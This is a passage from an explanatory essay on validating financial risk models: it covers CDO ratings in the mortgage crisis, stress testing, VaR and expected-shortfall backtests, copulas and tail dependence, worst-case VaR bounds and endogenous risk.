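The middle slice of the CDO-squared is the dangerous one. Under the original assumptions, it is rated AAA. The 40 slices behind it lose less than 1% of their value on average, and the total loss stays close to that average because the CDOs are independent of each other. The junior slice, which absorbs the first 6% of losses, therefore looks like ample protection. When the bonds' chance of default doubles to 10%, the expected payoff of the 40 slices falls by 8%. An average loss of that size uses up the whole junior slice, and the middle slice loses half of its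 expected payoff.

The senior slice of the CDO-squared keeps its rating in every case shown. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that different CDOs share no risks, which would be false if house prices fell nationally. CDOs backed by other structured securities made up 2.6% of the market in 1998 and 55% in 2006. Of 30 AAA slices of asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, agencies later cut 27 to below investment grade ("junk").

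In March 2007, an analyst at the fund manager First Pacific Advisors ran something like a stress test by telephone, asking the rating agency Fitch what drove its model for subprime securities. According to a speech his chief executive gave that June, Fitch's staff named credit scores and house prices rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. It would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, and they said the damage might then reach the AA or AAA slices.

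### The argument for stress validation

These cases make it possible to examine the argument for out-of-sample stress validation one claim at a time:

1. A model fitted to ordinary times can be badly wrong in severe ones.
2. Running it under severe conditions would reveal this before the losses arrive.
3. Someone could choose suitable conditions without knowing the future.
4. The institution or its regulator would act on the result.
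5. Acting would cost less than the losses it prevented.

The mortgage record is strong evidence that models can be badly wrong in severe conditions. The OFHEO model missed about four-fifths of defaults in 2008 even when it was given the correct house prices.

Whether a severe scenario reveals a model's error depends on where the error is. Fitch's model depended openly on rising house prices, so entering flat prices would have exposed the problem. Entering a crash into OFHEO's original model would have revealed less, because the model understated how strongly defaults would respond. Even with the actual price path, its requirement would not have exceeded the 0.45% minimum until the end of 2007. A validator would also have had to vary the model's coefficients, for example by supposing that the riskiest loans default at sixteen times the rate of the safest instead of four.

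The subprime default model is an even harder case, because testing it on any path of house prices would not have shown that lenders had stopped checking borrowers. But comparing its forecasts with results would have given some warning, since two years of results on the 2001 loans were available by the end of 2003 and were already worse than predicted.

The economic cost of acting on a warning is the least studied part of the argument. Frame and colleagues note that setting capital by a scenario severe enough to make failure impossible might cost more than the stability is worth. They also doubt that a late warning would have been painless, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly, charge more or shrink, which would have made mortgages scarcer and might have deepened the crisis. The same response in 2004 would presumably have done less harm,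 but their reconstructed test would not have required it then.

### Would a validator in 2005 have chosen a national fall in house prices?

An obvious objection is that this is hindsight, since US house-price indices had never recorded a national fall as large as the one after 2006. Rajan and colleagues cite research showing that analysts could have predicted how foreclosures would respond to falling prices, but that market participants thought a fall unlikely. Critics of OFHEO often had other concerns. In autumn 2006, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a critique proposing improvements to the stress test so that it would measure interest-rate risk accurately.

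The objection is right that nobody could fairly blame a validator for failing to anticipate an 18% fall in house prices. But a validator in 2005 could have used the 11% national fall that OFHEO had already published in its 2001 rule. The weakest part of that scenario was that prices rose for the first ten quarters. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so a validator who knew the mortgage research could have moved the fall to the beginning without making a forecast. Frame and colleagues compared only the two complete price paths, so it isn't clear how much this change alone would have helped.

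The objection has much less force against the rating models. A validator could have looked for the point at which a AAA rating stopped being justified, without forecasting a crash. In the simulated CDO-squared, raising the default rate from 5% to 7.5% reduced a AAA slice to BBB. The validator would then have had to judge only whether anyone knew the default rate that precisely. Subprime loans had too short a history for anyone to know it that well.

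### Would anyone have acted on the result?

OFHEO was badly placed to act. The 1992 law required it to describe the test fully enough for anyone to reproduce it, so OFHEO published every equation and coefficient. Any important change then required a new round of public notice and comment. Congress also controlled OFHEO's budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had many allies in Congress. The two companies together spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, the agency's initial 2005 budget included a provision that withheld the money until it replaced its director.

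A determined regulator using the best of the reconstructed models would have seen a warning in the third quarter of 2006. That would have been too late to restrict most of that year's loans, but early enough to restrict the 2007 loans, which performed about as badly.

Issuers paid the rating agencies to rate their securities, and some agency staff already knew about the models' weaknesses. Coval and colleagues quote messages that the US Securities and Exchange Commission found when it examined the agencies. In April 2007 an analyst wrote that her firm's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". She would have learned nothing new from a validator's report. Investors were freer to act on such weaknesses. The analyst at First Pacific needed only four questions to find out where Fitch's model broke down, and any investor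 who disliked the answers could decline to buy.

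## How much can a backtest show?

A trading model is much easier to check than a mortgage model, because a bank can compare its forecast with the actual result every day. Showing that a mortgage model is wrong may take years, because borrowers often don't default until long after the loan is made. In 1996, when the Basel Committee let banks use their own VaR models to set capital, it tied the amount of capital to a backtest on the latest 250 trading days.

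### Counting exceptions

If a 99% VaR is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception. The standard test also assumes that days are independent, so an exception today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. With a daily chance *p*, any particular sequence of *n* days with *x* exceptions has a probability of *p*ˣ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying by the number of ways to pick *x* days out of *n* gives the binomial distribution:

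chance of exactly *x* exceptions = [*n*! / (*x*! × (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*ˣ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

For 250 days and a *p* of 1%, the chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding the chances for two, three and four brings the total to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time.

The Committee divided the possible exception counts into three zones. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives the formula for a bank's market risk capital, which was usually its average ten-day VaR over the past 60 days times a multiplier, plus an amount for credit risk. More exceptions meant a higher multiplier.

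| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Chance that a correct model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | – |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% |

A bank with an average VaR of $100 million would hold $300 million of capital in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten. The Committee chose the increase at five exceptions to correct the error that they suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the model's 99% VaR is in fact a 98% VaR. Under a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so the correction raises the multiplier from 3 to roughly 3.4.

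The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, keeps the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. Its multipliers run from 1.50 to 2.00. They apply to a capital measure based on ES, so lower multipliers don't necessarily mean less capital.

### How often the count misleads

A model's coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within its VaR. The table shows how often a supervisor would make each kind of mistake with 250 days of data.

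| Supervisor rejects a model at | Rejects a correct model | Accepts one with 98% coverage | Accepts one with 97% coverage | Accepts one with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If a bank's 99% VaR has actual coverage of 98%, it will have twice as many exceptions as the bank claims. Under a normal distribution, a bank gets 98% coverage if it sets VaR about 12% too low, and 97% if it sets VaR about 19% too low. The shortfall is bigger with fatter tails. Campbell puts it at 27% for a model with 97% coverage when returns follow a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom.

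False alarms also become more likely as more banks are tested. If twenty banks all had perfect models and independent results, there would be a 90% chance of at least one landing in the yellow zone or worse in any given year. The Committee knew that no single cut-off would keep both errors low, so it made the yellow zone a matter for judgement. A bank with five to nine exceptions faces a higher multiplier unless it shows that its model is sound.

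Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a more formal version of the count. As Campbell presents it, the test statistic is:

LR = 2 × ln { [*p̂*ˣ × (1 − *p̂*)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [*p*ˣ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ] }

Here *p̂* is the observed rate of exceptions, *x*/*n*, and *p* is the promised rate of 1%. The fraction compares how well the two rates fit the record. The statistic is zero if the rates are equal. If the VaR is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off, only about 5% of the time. Over 250 days, four exceptions give 0.77, five give 1.96, seven give 5.50 and ten give 12.96, so the evidence against a model becomes significant by this cut-off at seven exceptions.

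The test can also detect a VaR that is too high, which the Basel zones do not. But it has little power with only one year of data. Campbell reports that one year of data gives about a 65% chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage, and two years about 90%. He also simulated a year of trading 1,000 times with varying volatility, and tested a model that assumed constant volatility. Kupiec's test rejected this model in only 25.5% of the simulated years. A test that also used less extreme losses, at the 5% and 10% levels, rejected it in 33.3%.

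### Why clusters matter

Suppose a bank has four exceptions in a year, all on consecutive days. It stays in the green zone, and its Kupiec statistic of 0.77 is too low to reject the model. Yet three of the four days that followed an exception were also exceptions, while the model implies a rate of 1%.

Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for this in 1998. It sorts days by whether the day before had an exception, and compares the rate of exceptions in the two groups. For this bank, three of the four days after an exception had another one, compared with one of the 245 days after a quiet day. The test statistic, like Kupiec's, is twice the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods, here for a model with two separate rates and a model with a single rate. The result is about 23.5, far above the same cut-off of 3.84.

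A bank that has one loss beyond its VaR can usually sell positions or raise capital before the next one. After four in a row, it may have to do both while prices are falling and buyers are scarce. Campbell adds that when exceptions cluster, the bank's capital has been too low throughout that period, because capital depends on VaR. Four clustered exceptions may therefore be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, but only the eight would raise the multiplier.

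Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days, so it would have found no clustering if the same bank's exceptions had come every other day. A later test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the time between exceptions. In one simulated setting, it detected a bad model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the original test. Analysts can also test the rate and the clustering together, but the combined test is somewhat less likely to detect a bad model if only one of them is wrong.

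### Six banks in 1998

The earlier study of six large US banks around the Russian default shows how these tests work on real models. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the banks' daily VaR with their trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Adding up the figures for the six banks gives this:

| Period | Trading days, all banks | Exceptions expected at 1% | Actual exceptions |
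|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| All other days | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |

Overall, the banks had fewer than half as many exceptions as expected, and almost all of them came in three months. The exceptions were also large. At three of the banks, the average exception exceeded VaR by more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily trading results.

Only one bank had five or more exceptions, so the other five banks would have stayed in the green zone throughout. The test of the exception rate rejected one bank's VaR because it had too few exceptions. Christoffersen's test detected clustering at two banks. It did not detect clustering at a third bank, where all three exceptions fell within the same three months, apparently because no two came on consecutive days.

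Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a GARCH model from each bank's trading results. At four of the five banks that had exceptions in the crisis months, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% from the previous three months. Changes in the banks' own VaRs ranged from a 20% fall to a 30% rise. But the formal tests gave little basis for preferring either approach, since a handful of exceptions can be too few to reveal even an obvious difference in how the models behave.

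The rules probably encouraged this pattern. Banks had to use at least a year of market data, which slowed their response to rising volatility, and the backtest penalised only a VaR that was too low. Some banks also added up the VaRs of separate parts of the business as if they would all have their worst day together.

### Why is expected shortfall harder to backtest?

A VaR forecast gives a yes-or-no result every day. A year-long test of a 97.5% ES forecast uses only about six days of losses, and one very large loss can greatly change their average, so it is hard to tell a bad forecast from bad luck.

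VaR also has the theoretical property of being elicitable, which means that some penalty rule gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty. Suppose a bank pays a $99 penalty for every dollar by which a loss exceeds its forecast, and $1 for every dollar by which the loss falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar saves $99 on days with larger losses and costs $1 on all the others. These balance when losses exceed the forecast on 1% of days, so the bank minimises its average penalty by reporting its true 99% VaR. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such rule exists for ES.

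An example shows why, using the average loss in the worst half of cases to keep the numbers simple. Portfolio A always loses $2 million. Portfolio B loses $4 million a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The worst half of cases averages $2 million for both. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the bank loses $4 million in an eighth of cases and $2 million in half of them, so its worst half averages $2.5 million. But a penalty rule that made $2 million the best forecast for both A and B would also make it the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected penalty for any forecast there is the average of its expected penalties for A and B. No penalty rule can therefore make the correct figure the best forecast in all three cases.

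Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking models against each other and not for testing one model, as Moldenhauer and Pitera (2018) recount in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*. They were replying to the view, held by many, that nobody could backtest ES properly. Their argument seems right, because a tester doesn't need a penalty rule to notice that tail losses are repeatedly twice the forecast.

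One of Acerbi and Székely's tests divides the loss on each exception day by that day's ES forecast and adds up the results. Over 250 days, a correct 97.5% model should have 6.25 exceptions with an average ratio of 1, so the total should be about 6.25. Nine exceptions at 1.2 times ES would give 10.8, a sign that the model understates risk. To find how often chance alone would produce such a total, the tester simulates losses from the bank's model, which requires the model's whole tail, not only its ES. Errors in the number and size of exceptions can also cancel, since five exceptions at 1.25 times ES give 6.25.

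Moldenhauer and Pitera propose a backtest closer to the Basel count. They add each day's ES to that day's profit or loss, sort the results from worst to best, and count how many of the worst days they can add up while the total stays negative. Suppose ES is $10 million every day and the seven largest losses are $16, $13, $11, $9, $8, $7 and $6 million. After adding ES, the worst six days total -$4 million and the worst seven total zero. The count is therefore six, or 2.4% of 250 days, which is about what a 97.5% ES should produce.

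Supervisors can also rank ES models if banks report VaR along with ES. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that the two are elicitable as a pair. Once VaR is known, ES depends only on the average loss beyond it, and averages are easy to score. A supervisor could therefore score a bank's model and a standard one on the same days to see which does better, though both might be poor.

Most of these tests assume that someone picks a period in advance and looks at the result once. Supervisors look repeatedly, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, point to work by Wang and colleagues (2026) on "e-backtests", which stay valid however often anyone looks. They work by betting against the model. For a 99% VaR, a bettor starts with $1 and each day stakes 1% of her money on an exception, at fair odds of $100 back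 for each dollar staked. If the VaR is right, the chance that she *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%, so reaching it is good evidence against the model. Five exceptions within 49 trading days would be enough. For ES, the payout grows with the size of the loss beyond VaR.

In the earlier example, where volatility jumped from 1% to 4%, five exceptions would take about 18 days. The Basel count would reach the yellow zone at least as soon, but this alarm would be far more trustworthy.

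### How much data would be enough?

A backtest compares results with a forecast, which is an estimate from limited data. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, simulated returns from known distributions, estimated VaR and ES from samples of different lengths, and recorded how far the estimates were from the true values. The table shows the range that contained 99% of the estimates, as a multiple of the true value, for a distribution with very fat tails.

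| Data | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 4 years | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 50 years | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

Resampling the historical returns of actual US stocks gave a narrower range for VaR, 0.65 to 1.49, with 300 days of data. With 5,000 days, about 20 years, the range was still 0.84 to 1.20.

In a 2016 version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou wrote that these estimates need half a century of daily data to behave as large-sample theory predicts, and that risk forecasts from the usual sample sizes are "virtually indistinguishable from random noise". The second claim goes too far, because an estimate that is probably within a factor of two can still distinguish a cautious portfolio from one with five times the risk, though it is much too rough to support a capital requirement stated to the nearest million.

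Fifty years of data wouldn't solve the problem either, because the simulations assume that every day comes from the same distribution, and no bank's markets stay the same for that long.

Banks can also exploit this imprecision to under-report risk. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that a bank with moderately fat-tailed returns could report a VaR about 5% below the true figure and still have the same 89% chance of a green result as a bank with a correct model. Fatter tails allow more under-reporting, which gives a bank that wants to under-report a reason to pick positions with rare, very large losses. Danielsson and Zhou suggest estimating a less extreme figure, such as the 90% VaR, and scaling it up. The 90% VaR would be easier to test because losses exceed it more often, but the scaling depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, where data are scarcest.

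### What a pass or a fail justifies

The meaning of a backtest result depends on how common bad models are. Suppose that out of 1,000 banks, 900 have a correct VaR and 100 have one with only 97% coverage. In a typical year, 97 of the good models and 87 of the bad ones would have five or more exceptions. More than half the banks with at least five would therefore have nothing wrong with their models, so five or six exceptions justify investigating a model but not concluding that it is bad. Ten or more exceptions are much stronger evidence, because about 22 of the bad models would have that many and probably none of the good ones.

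The number of exceptions in a backtest doesn't identify their cause. The Basel Committee's 1996 list of possible causes included an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, a missing risk factor, bad luck, and a jump in volatility. Banks can narrow this down by running separate backtests for parts of the business, which current rules require for individual trading desks. They can also recalculate each day's result as if nobody had traded after the previous close. If the exceptions disappear, the day's trading probably caused them, not the model.

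A major shift in markets can produce ten exceptions that all have the same cause. The Committee said that a supervisor might then simply require the bank to update its model quickly, but it wanted this leniency only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". That is a reasonable rule for penalties, but the cause of the exceptions matters less to anyone relying on the VaR, because the number is wrong either way until the model is updated.

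A pass justifies using the model for similar positions in similar markets, although a model with 98% coverage passes almost half the time. It doesn't show how the model would perform in a crash that the test period didn't contain. Cai and colleagues try to learn more from ordinary days by backtesting scenario tables, which list what a portfolio would gain or lose if, for example, the S&P 500 fell by 3%. Each day's market move is a scenario, even if a mild one, so a bank can enter yesterday's portfolio and today's move and compare the predicted result with the actual one. Their method puts a range around each prediction and widens it when results fall outside too often.

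In experiments with S&P 500 options, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary scenario tables could substantially understate risk, even for portfolios that looked safe. These tables usually hold every other market factor fixed, while in reality the factors move together. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that ranges can be right on average and still too narrow in extreme scenarios. They propose giving more weight to past days that resemble the scenario, but almost no past days resemble a 20% fall in one day.

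## Why are rare joint events so hard to test?

A market rarely falls 20% in a day, and two markets do so on the same day even more rarely. Suppose a bank has two positions, A and B, and each has a severe loss on one day in 100. The losses coincide on one day in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), or about once in 40 years of trading, if they are independent, but on one day in 100 if they always occur together. The bank cannot tell which case is closer to the truth from each position's loss distribution alone.

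The correlation between two assets narrows the range of possible probabilities that both will have extreme losses together, but it doesn't determine that probability. Correlation is an average over all days, and nearly all days are ordinary, so two pairs of assets can have the same correlation and behave very differently on their worst days.

### Copulas and tail dependence

To study how A and B move together, statisticians replace each day's return with its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The copula is the joint distribution of the two ranks:

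*C*(*u*, *v*) = chance that A is in its worst share *u* of days and B is in its worst share *v*

For independent assets, *C*(*u*, *v*) is simply *u* × *v*. If *F*ᴬ and *F*ᴮ are the separate distributions of the two returns, which statisticians call marginals, then by a theorem of Abe Sklar:

chance that A's return is at most *x* and B's is at most *y* = *C*(*F*ᴬ(*x*), *F*ᴮ(*y*))

A modeller can therefore choose the marginals and the copula separately, for example by combining fat-tailed marginals with any copula. Tail dependence measures what the copula implies about extremes:

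*λ* = limit of *C*(*u*, *u*) / *u* as *u* approaches zero

Tail dependence is the chance that one asset has an extreme loss given that another has an equally rare one, in the limit as the losses become more extreme. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, compare two common copulas that give very different values for this chance.

The Gaussian copula is the copula of two normal variables with correlation *ρ*. If A's loss is *h* standard deviations, B's expected loss is only *ρh*. To match A's loss, B's loss must exceed that expectation by *h* × √[(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)] times the standard deviation of B's loss given A's loss. With a correlation of 0.5, this multiple is 1.3 when *h* is 2.33 and 5.8 when *h* is 10. It grows without limit as *h* rises, so *λ* is zero for any correlation below one.

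The Student *t* copula comes from two correlated normal variables that a shared random factor scales up or down together, much as a volatile day enlarges moves in every market. An extreme loss on A is then a sign that the factor was large that day, which makes an extreme loss on B more likely too. If *ν* is the number of degrees of freedom (fewer means fatter tails), the gap that B has to cover stops growing, and:

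*λ* = 2 × chance that a *t* variable with *ν* + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds √[(*ν* + 1)(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)]

The factor of two accounts for the two ways to reach the limit, with A exactly at the threshold and B beyond it, or the reverse. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the square root is 1.29. A *t* variable with five degrees of freedom exceeds 1.29 with a probability of 12.7%, so *λ* is about 0.25. Even with a correlation of zero, *λ* is about 0.08.

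The table shows the chance that B has a loss of a given rarity when A has one, with a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas.

| Rarity of each loss | Independent | Gaussian copula | *t* copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1 day in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |

Losses with zero tail dependence can still be dependent. Under the Gaussian copula, one-in-100-day losses coincide 13 times as often as independent losses would. But the copulas differ more and more as the losses become rarer. The coefficient *λ* is calculated only from losses of equal rarity. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) shows that this can greatly understate tail dependence for some copulas, but proves that it does not for the Gaussian one.

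### Counting coincidences in 1,000 days

For the bank's two positions, the Gaussian copula implies a joint loss roughly once in 775 days, and the *t* copula once in about 350 days. In 1,000 days, about four years of trading, the bank should therefore expect 1.3 joint losses under the first and 2.9 under the second. If days are independent, the chances of each count are:

| Joint losses in 1,000 days | Gaussian copula | *t* copula |
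|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 6% |
| 1 | 35% | 16% |
| 2 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 22% |
| 4 or more | 4% | 33% |

Observing two joint losses is an ordinary result and does not favor either copula. A tester who rejects the Gaussian copula after four or more joint losses would wrongly reject it only 4% of the time, but would miss the *t* copula about two-thirds of the time. With 20 years of data and a similar false-alarm rate, the tester would detect the *t* copula about three-quarters of the time, if the dependence stayed the same throughout.

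As the number of assets grows, the Gaussian and *t* copulas give increasingly different probabilities of a joint loss, and there are fewer joint losses to test them against. Suppose a bank holds five positions, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Under the Gaussian copula, all five have a one-in-100-day loss on the same day about once in 53 years. Under the *t* copula, this happens about once in seven years. The probability that a 1,000-day record contains no such day is 93% under the Gaussian copula and 56% under the *t* copula, so a bank that saw none in that time would have learned very little about which copula is right.

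This matters for the capital held against large loan portfolios. Siburg (2026), in *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures*, considers a portfolio of many similar loans whose losses depend on one common factor, such as the state of the economy. The portfolio is modelled with a Gaussian copula and then with a *t* copula with four degrees of freedom, with practically the same overall dependence. If each loan has a 1% chance of default, 14.6% of the loans default in a one-in-1,000 outcome under the Gaussian copula and 42.7% under the *t* copula.

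### What ordinary days reveal about the tail

Counting joint extremes ignores most of the data, and a test that uses every day can do much better. Malevergne and Sornette's test converts each asset's returns to a normal scale and combines them into one number per day, which should follow a known distribution if the copula is Gaussian. They simulated 1,000 pairs of series, each 1,250 days long, from a *t* distribution. The test easily distinguished most of the pairs from Gaussian ones with four degrees of freedom but could not with 20, even though tail dependence in the latter case still exceeds 10% when the correlation is above 0.7 or 0.8.

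In the test on real data, most pairs of large US stocks and many pairs of currencies were compatible with the Gaussian copula, but pairs of metals generally were not. For the German mark and the Swiss franc between 1994 and 1998, three measures of fit gave no reason to reject it. On a fourth, which gives more weight to the tails, a fit this poor would have had a 0.05% chance of occurring if the Gaussian copula were correct. Malevergne and Sornette suspected that a single unusual day was responsible. One day is not enough data to tell whether it was a chance event or reflected how the two currencies behave in a crisis.

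The success with four degrees of freedom also depends on assuming that the *t* copula holds in the tail. The test can reject the Gaussian copula using ordinary days, but it can't show what should replace it in the tail. A modeller who then picks the *t* copula is using a formula to infer the extremes from ordinary days. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical*, tested that choice on a large set of daily US and Japanese stock returns. The *t* copula worked well for strongly correlated pairs but became steadily worse as correlation fell. The errors ruled out the whole elliptical family, which includes the normal and *t* distributions.

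Without such a formula, testers can learn almost nothing about joint extremes from ordinary days. Siburg constructs a copula in which a one-in-1,000 event in one variable guarantees a one-in-100 event in the other, yet overall dependence is only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations, measures of overall dependence failed to distinguish a Gaussian copula from a *t* copula, and measures of tail-only dependence needed a few thousand observations to do so.

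### How bad could the total be?

A bank that knows each position's distribution but nothing about how the positions move together can still work out the range of possible VaRs for the total. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) calls this "dependence uncertainty". Suppose each position's result is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, so that each has a 99% VaR of $2.33 million. The table gives the 99% VaR of the total, in millions of dollars.

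| How the positions move together | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible VaR | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Independent | 3.3 | 23 |
| All move as one | 4.7 | 233 |
| Highest possible VaR | 5.2 | 267 |

The highest possible VaR for the total is above the sum of the separate VaRs. With two positions, this happens when the worst 1% of days are the same for both but in opposite order, so that A's very worst day is the mildest of B's bad ones. The total loss on those days is then never below $5.15 million, which is twice the loss that each position exceeds on 0.5% of days. So the banks in the 1998 study that added up their VaRs were being cautious, but they were not assuming the worst case. The expected shortfall (ES) of a total, by contrast, is never above the sum of the separate ESs.

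*Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) traces the solution for two losses to the mathematician G. D. Makarov. For larger portfolios, Paul Embrechts, Giovanni Puccetti and Ludger Rüschendorf developed the rearrangement algorithm. It starts from a table with a column of tail losses for each position and a row for each scenario. It then reorders one column at a time, placing its largest losses in the rows where the other columns have the smallest totals, until nothing changes. The row totals end up nearly equal, and the smallest of them approximates the highest possible VaR.

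These bounds are valid, but a bank could hardly set capital using a range from nothing to $267 million. *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018) reports that the bounds are also "impractically far apart" in real examples. Researchers have narrowed them by adding information about extremes, by assuming that part of the copula is known, or by allowing only copulas close to a chosen one. Each method requires knowing or assuming something about the dependence, which is hardest to know in the tail.

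### Do marginals or copulas cause more disagreement?

Banks choose a copula, so it matters how much the choice changes the risk estimate. Fritzsch, Timphus and Weiß (2021), in *Marginals Versus Copulas*, forecast the one-day VaR of a portfolio of ten stock, bond, commodity and real estate indices, using data from 2001 to 2018. They combined 20 GARCH-type models of the individual returns with nine models of dependence. Each day they kept only the combinations that had passed a backtest and measured how far a typical forecast was from the average one.

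The average disagreement about the 99% VaR was 0.052% of the portfolio's value when only the marginals varied and 0.157%, three times as much, when only the copula varied. For a $100,000 portfolio held for ten days, these figures correspond to $164 and $498. Across all the models, the disagreement averaged about 16% of the VaR and was larger for more extreme VaRs.

The backtest did little to resolve this disagreement, because on average 174 of the 180 combinations passed it for the 99% VaR. The average disagreement rose from 0.119% before 2008 to 0.286% in 2008 and 2009. Most of that increase reflects higher VaRs, which also more than doubled, but the disagreement grew somewhat faster.

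The three-to-one ratio probably overstates how much the copula matters for a careful bank. Fritzsch and colleagues included some copulas that use a single parameter for all ten assets, which they describe as very restrictive. Their models of individual returns were much more alike, and including historical simulation might have produced more disagreement among them. Still, a bank choosing among models that had all passed a backtest could have changed its capital noticeably by choosing a different copula.

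### Regimes change

A longer record helps only if the dependence stays the same. Suppose that A and B always have a Gaussian copula, but the correlation is 0.1 on half of all days and 0.9 on the other half. Over the whole record the correlation is 0.5, and A and B have one-in-100-day losses on the same day about once every 356 days. That is almost exactly the rate under the *t* copula, so a tester who counted joint losses for a century could not distinguish the two models.

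Joint losses occur about once in 5,200 days when the correlation is 0.1 and about once in 185 days when it is 0.9, so the bank needs to know which regime it is in. A century of data would give a precise estimate of the average of these rates, but that average is wrong in both regimes.

The currency data may show this. Depending on the measure of fit, 40% to 60% of the currency pairs were compatible with the Gaussian copula over the ten years from 1989 to 1998, compared with 47% to about 75% over the first five years and 66% to about 75% over the last five. Longer samples make a test more sensitive, which could explain the whole difference, but a change in how the currencies moved together would also make the full record look less Gaussian than either half.

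### When institutions sell together

Dependence can also change because of what investors do. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term for risk that arises within the financial system or that the system amplifies. Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently when crowds walked onto it on its opening day in June 2000. If a thousand people choose their steps independently, the chance that they all walk in step is practically zero. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the sway increased only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined.

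A similar process can link two assets that have nothing in common except their owners. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of capital and may hold assets of up to ten times that amount. It owns $5 billion each of A and B. If A falls 2%, the fund loses $100 million of capital, so its limit drops to $9 billion. It still holds $9.9 billion, so it has to sell $900 million. If it sells equal amounts of each, it sells $450 million of B, even though there has been no news about B. Twenty such funds would sell $9 billion of B, its price would fall, and they would have to sell again. If the funds had bought A and B only recently, past data on the two assets would not show this link.

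Danielsson and Shin find this pattern in the crash of 1987, in the 1998 unwinding of LTCM's trades and others that copied them, and in the dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998. Before the 1987 crash, funds worth around $100 billion used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. From 14 to 16 October the market fell about 10%. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October.

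The yen episode involved several markets at once. Hedge funds, banks and some companies had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy dollar assets, including US bonds. In the week of 5 October 1998, the dollar fell about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. That week, long-term interest rates also rose sharply relative to short-term ones in the US, UK and Germany, so long-term bond prices fell. Bad news about the dollar alone would presumably have hurt it against the mark too. Investors selling dollar assets to repay yen loans would explain both the dollar's uneven fall and the drop in bond prices.

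Danielsson and Shin go further and call a collapse "a near certainty" under the right conditions. Three episodes that ended badly can't establish that, because they leave out any crowded trades that people unwound quietly. The narrower claim is well supported and is enough to undermine a copula fitted to calm years, since the dependence the copula describes can change when the owners or their debts change. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) later formalized the idea in a model where traders' beliefs about risk change how they trade, and their trading determines how risky the market is.

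### Is a probability necessary?

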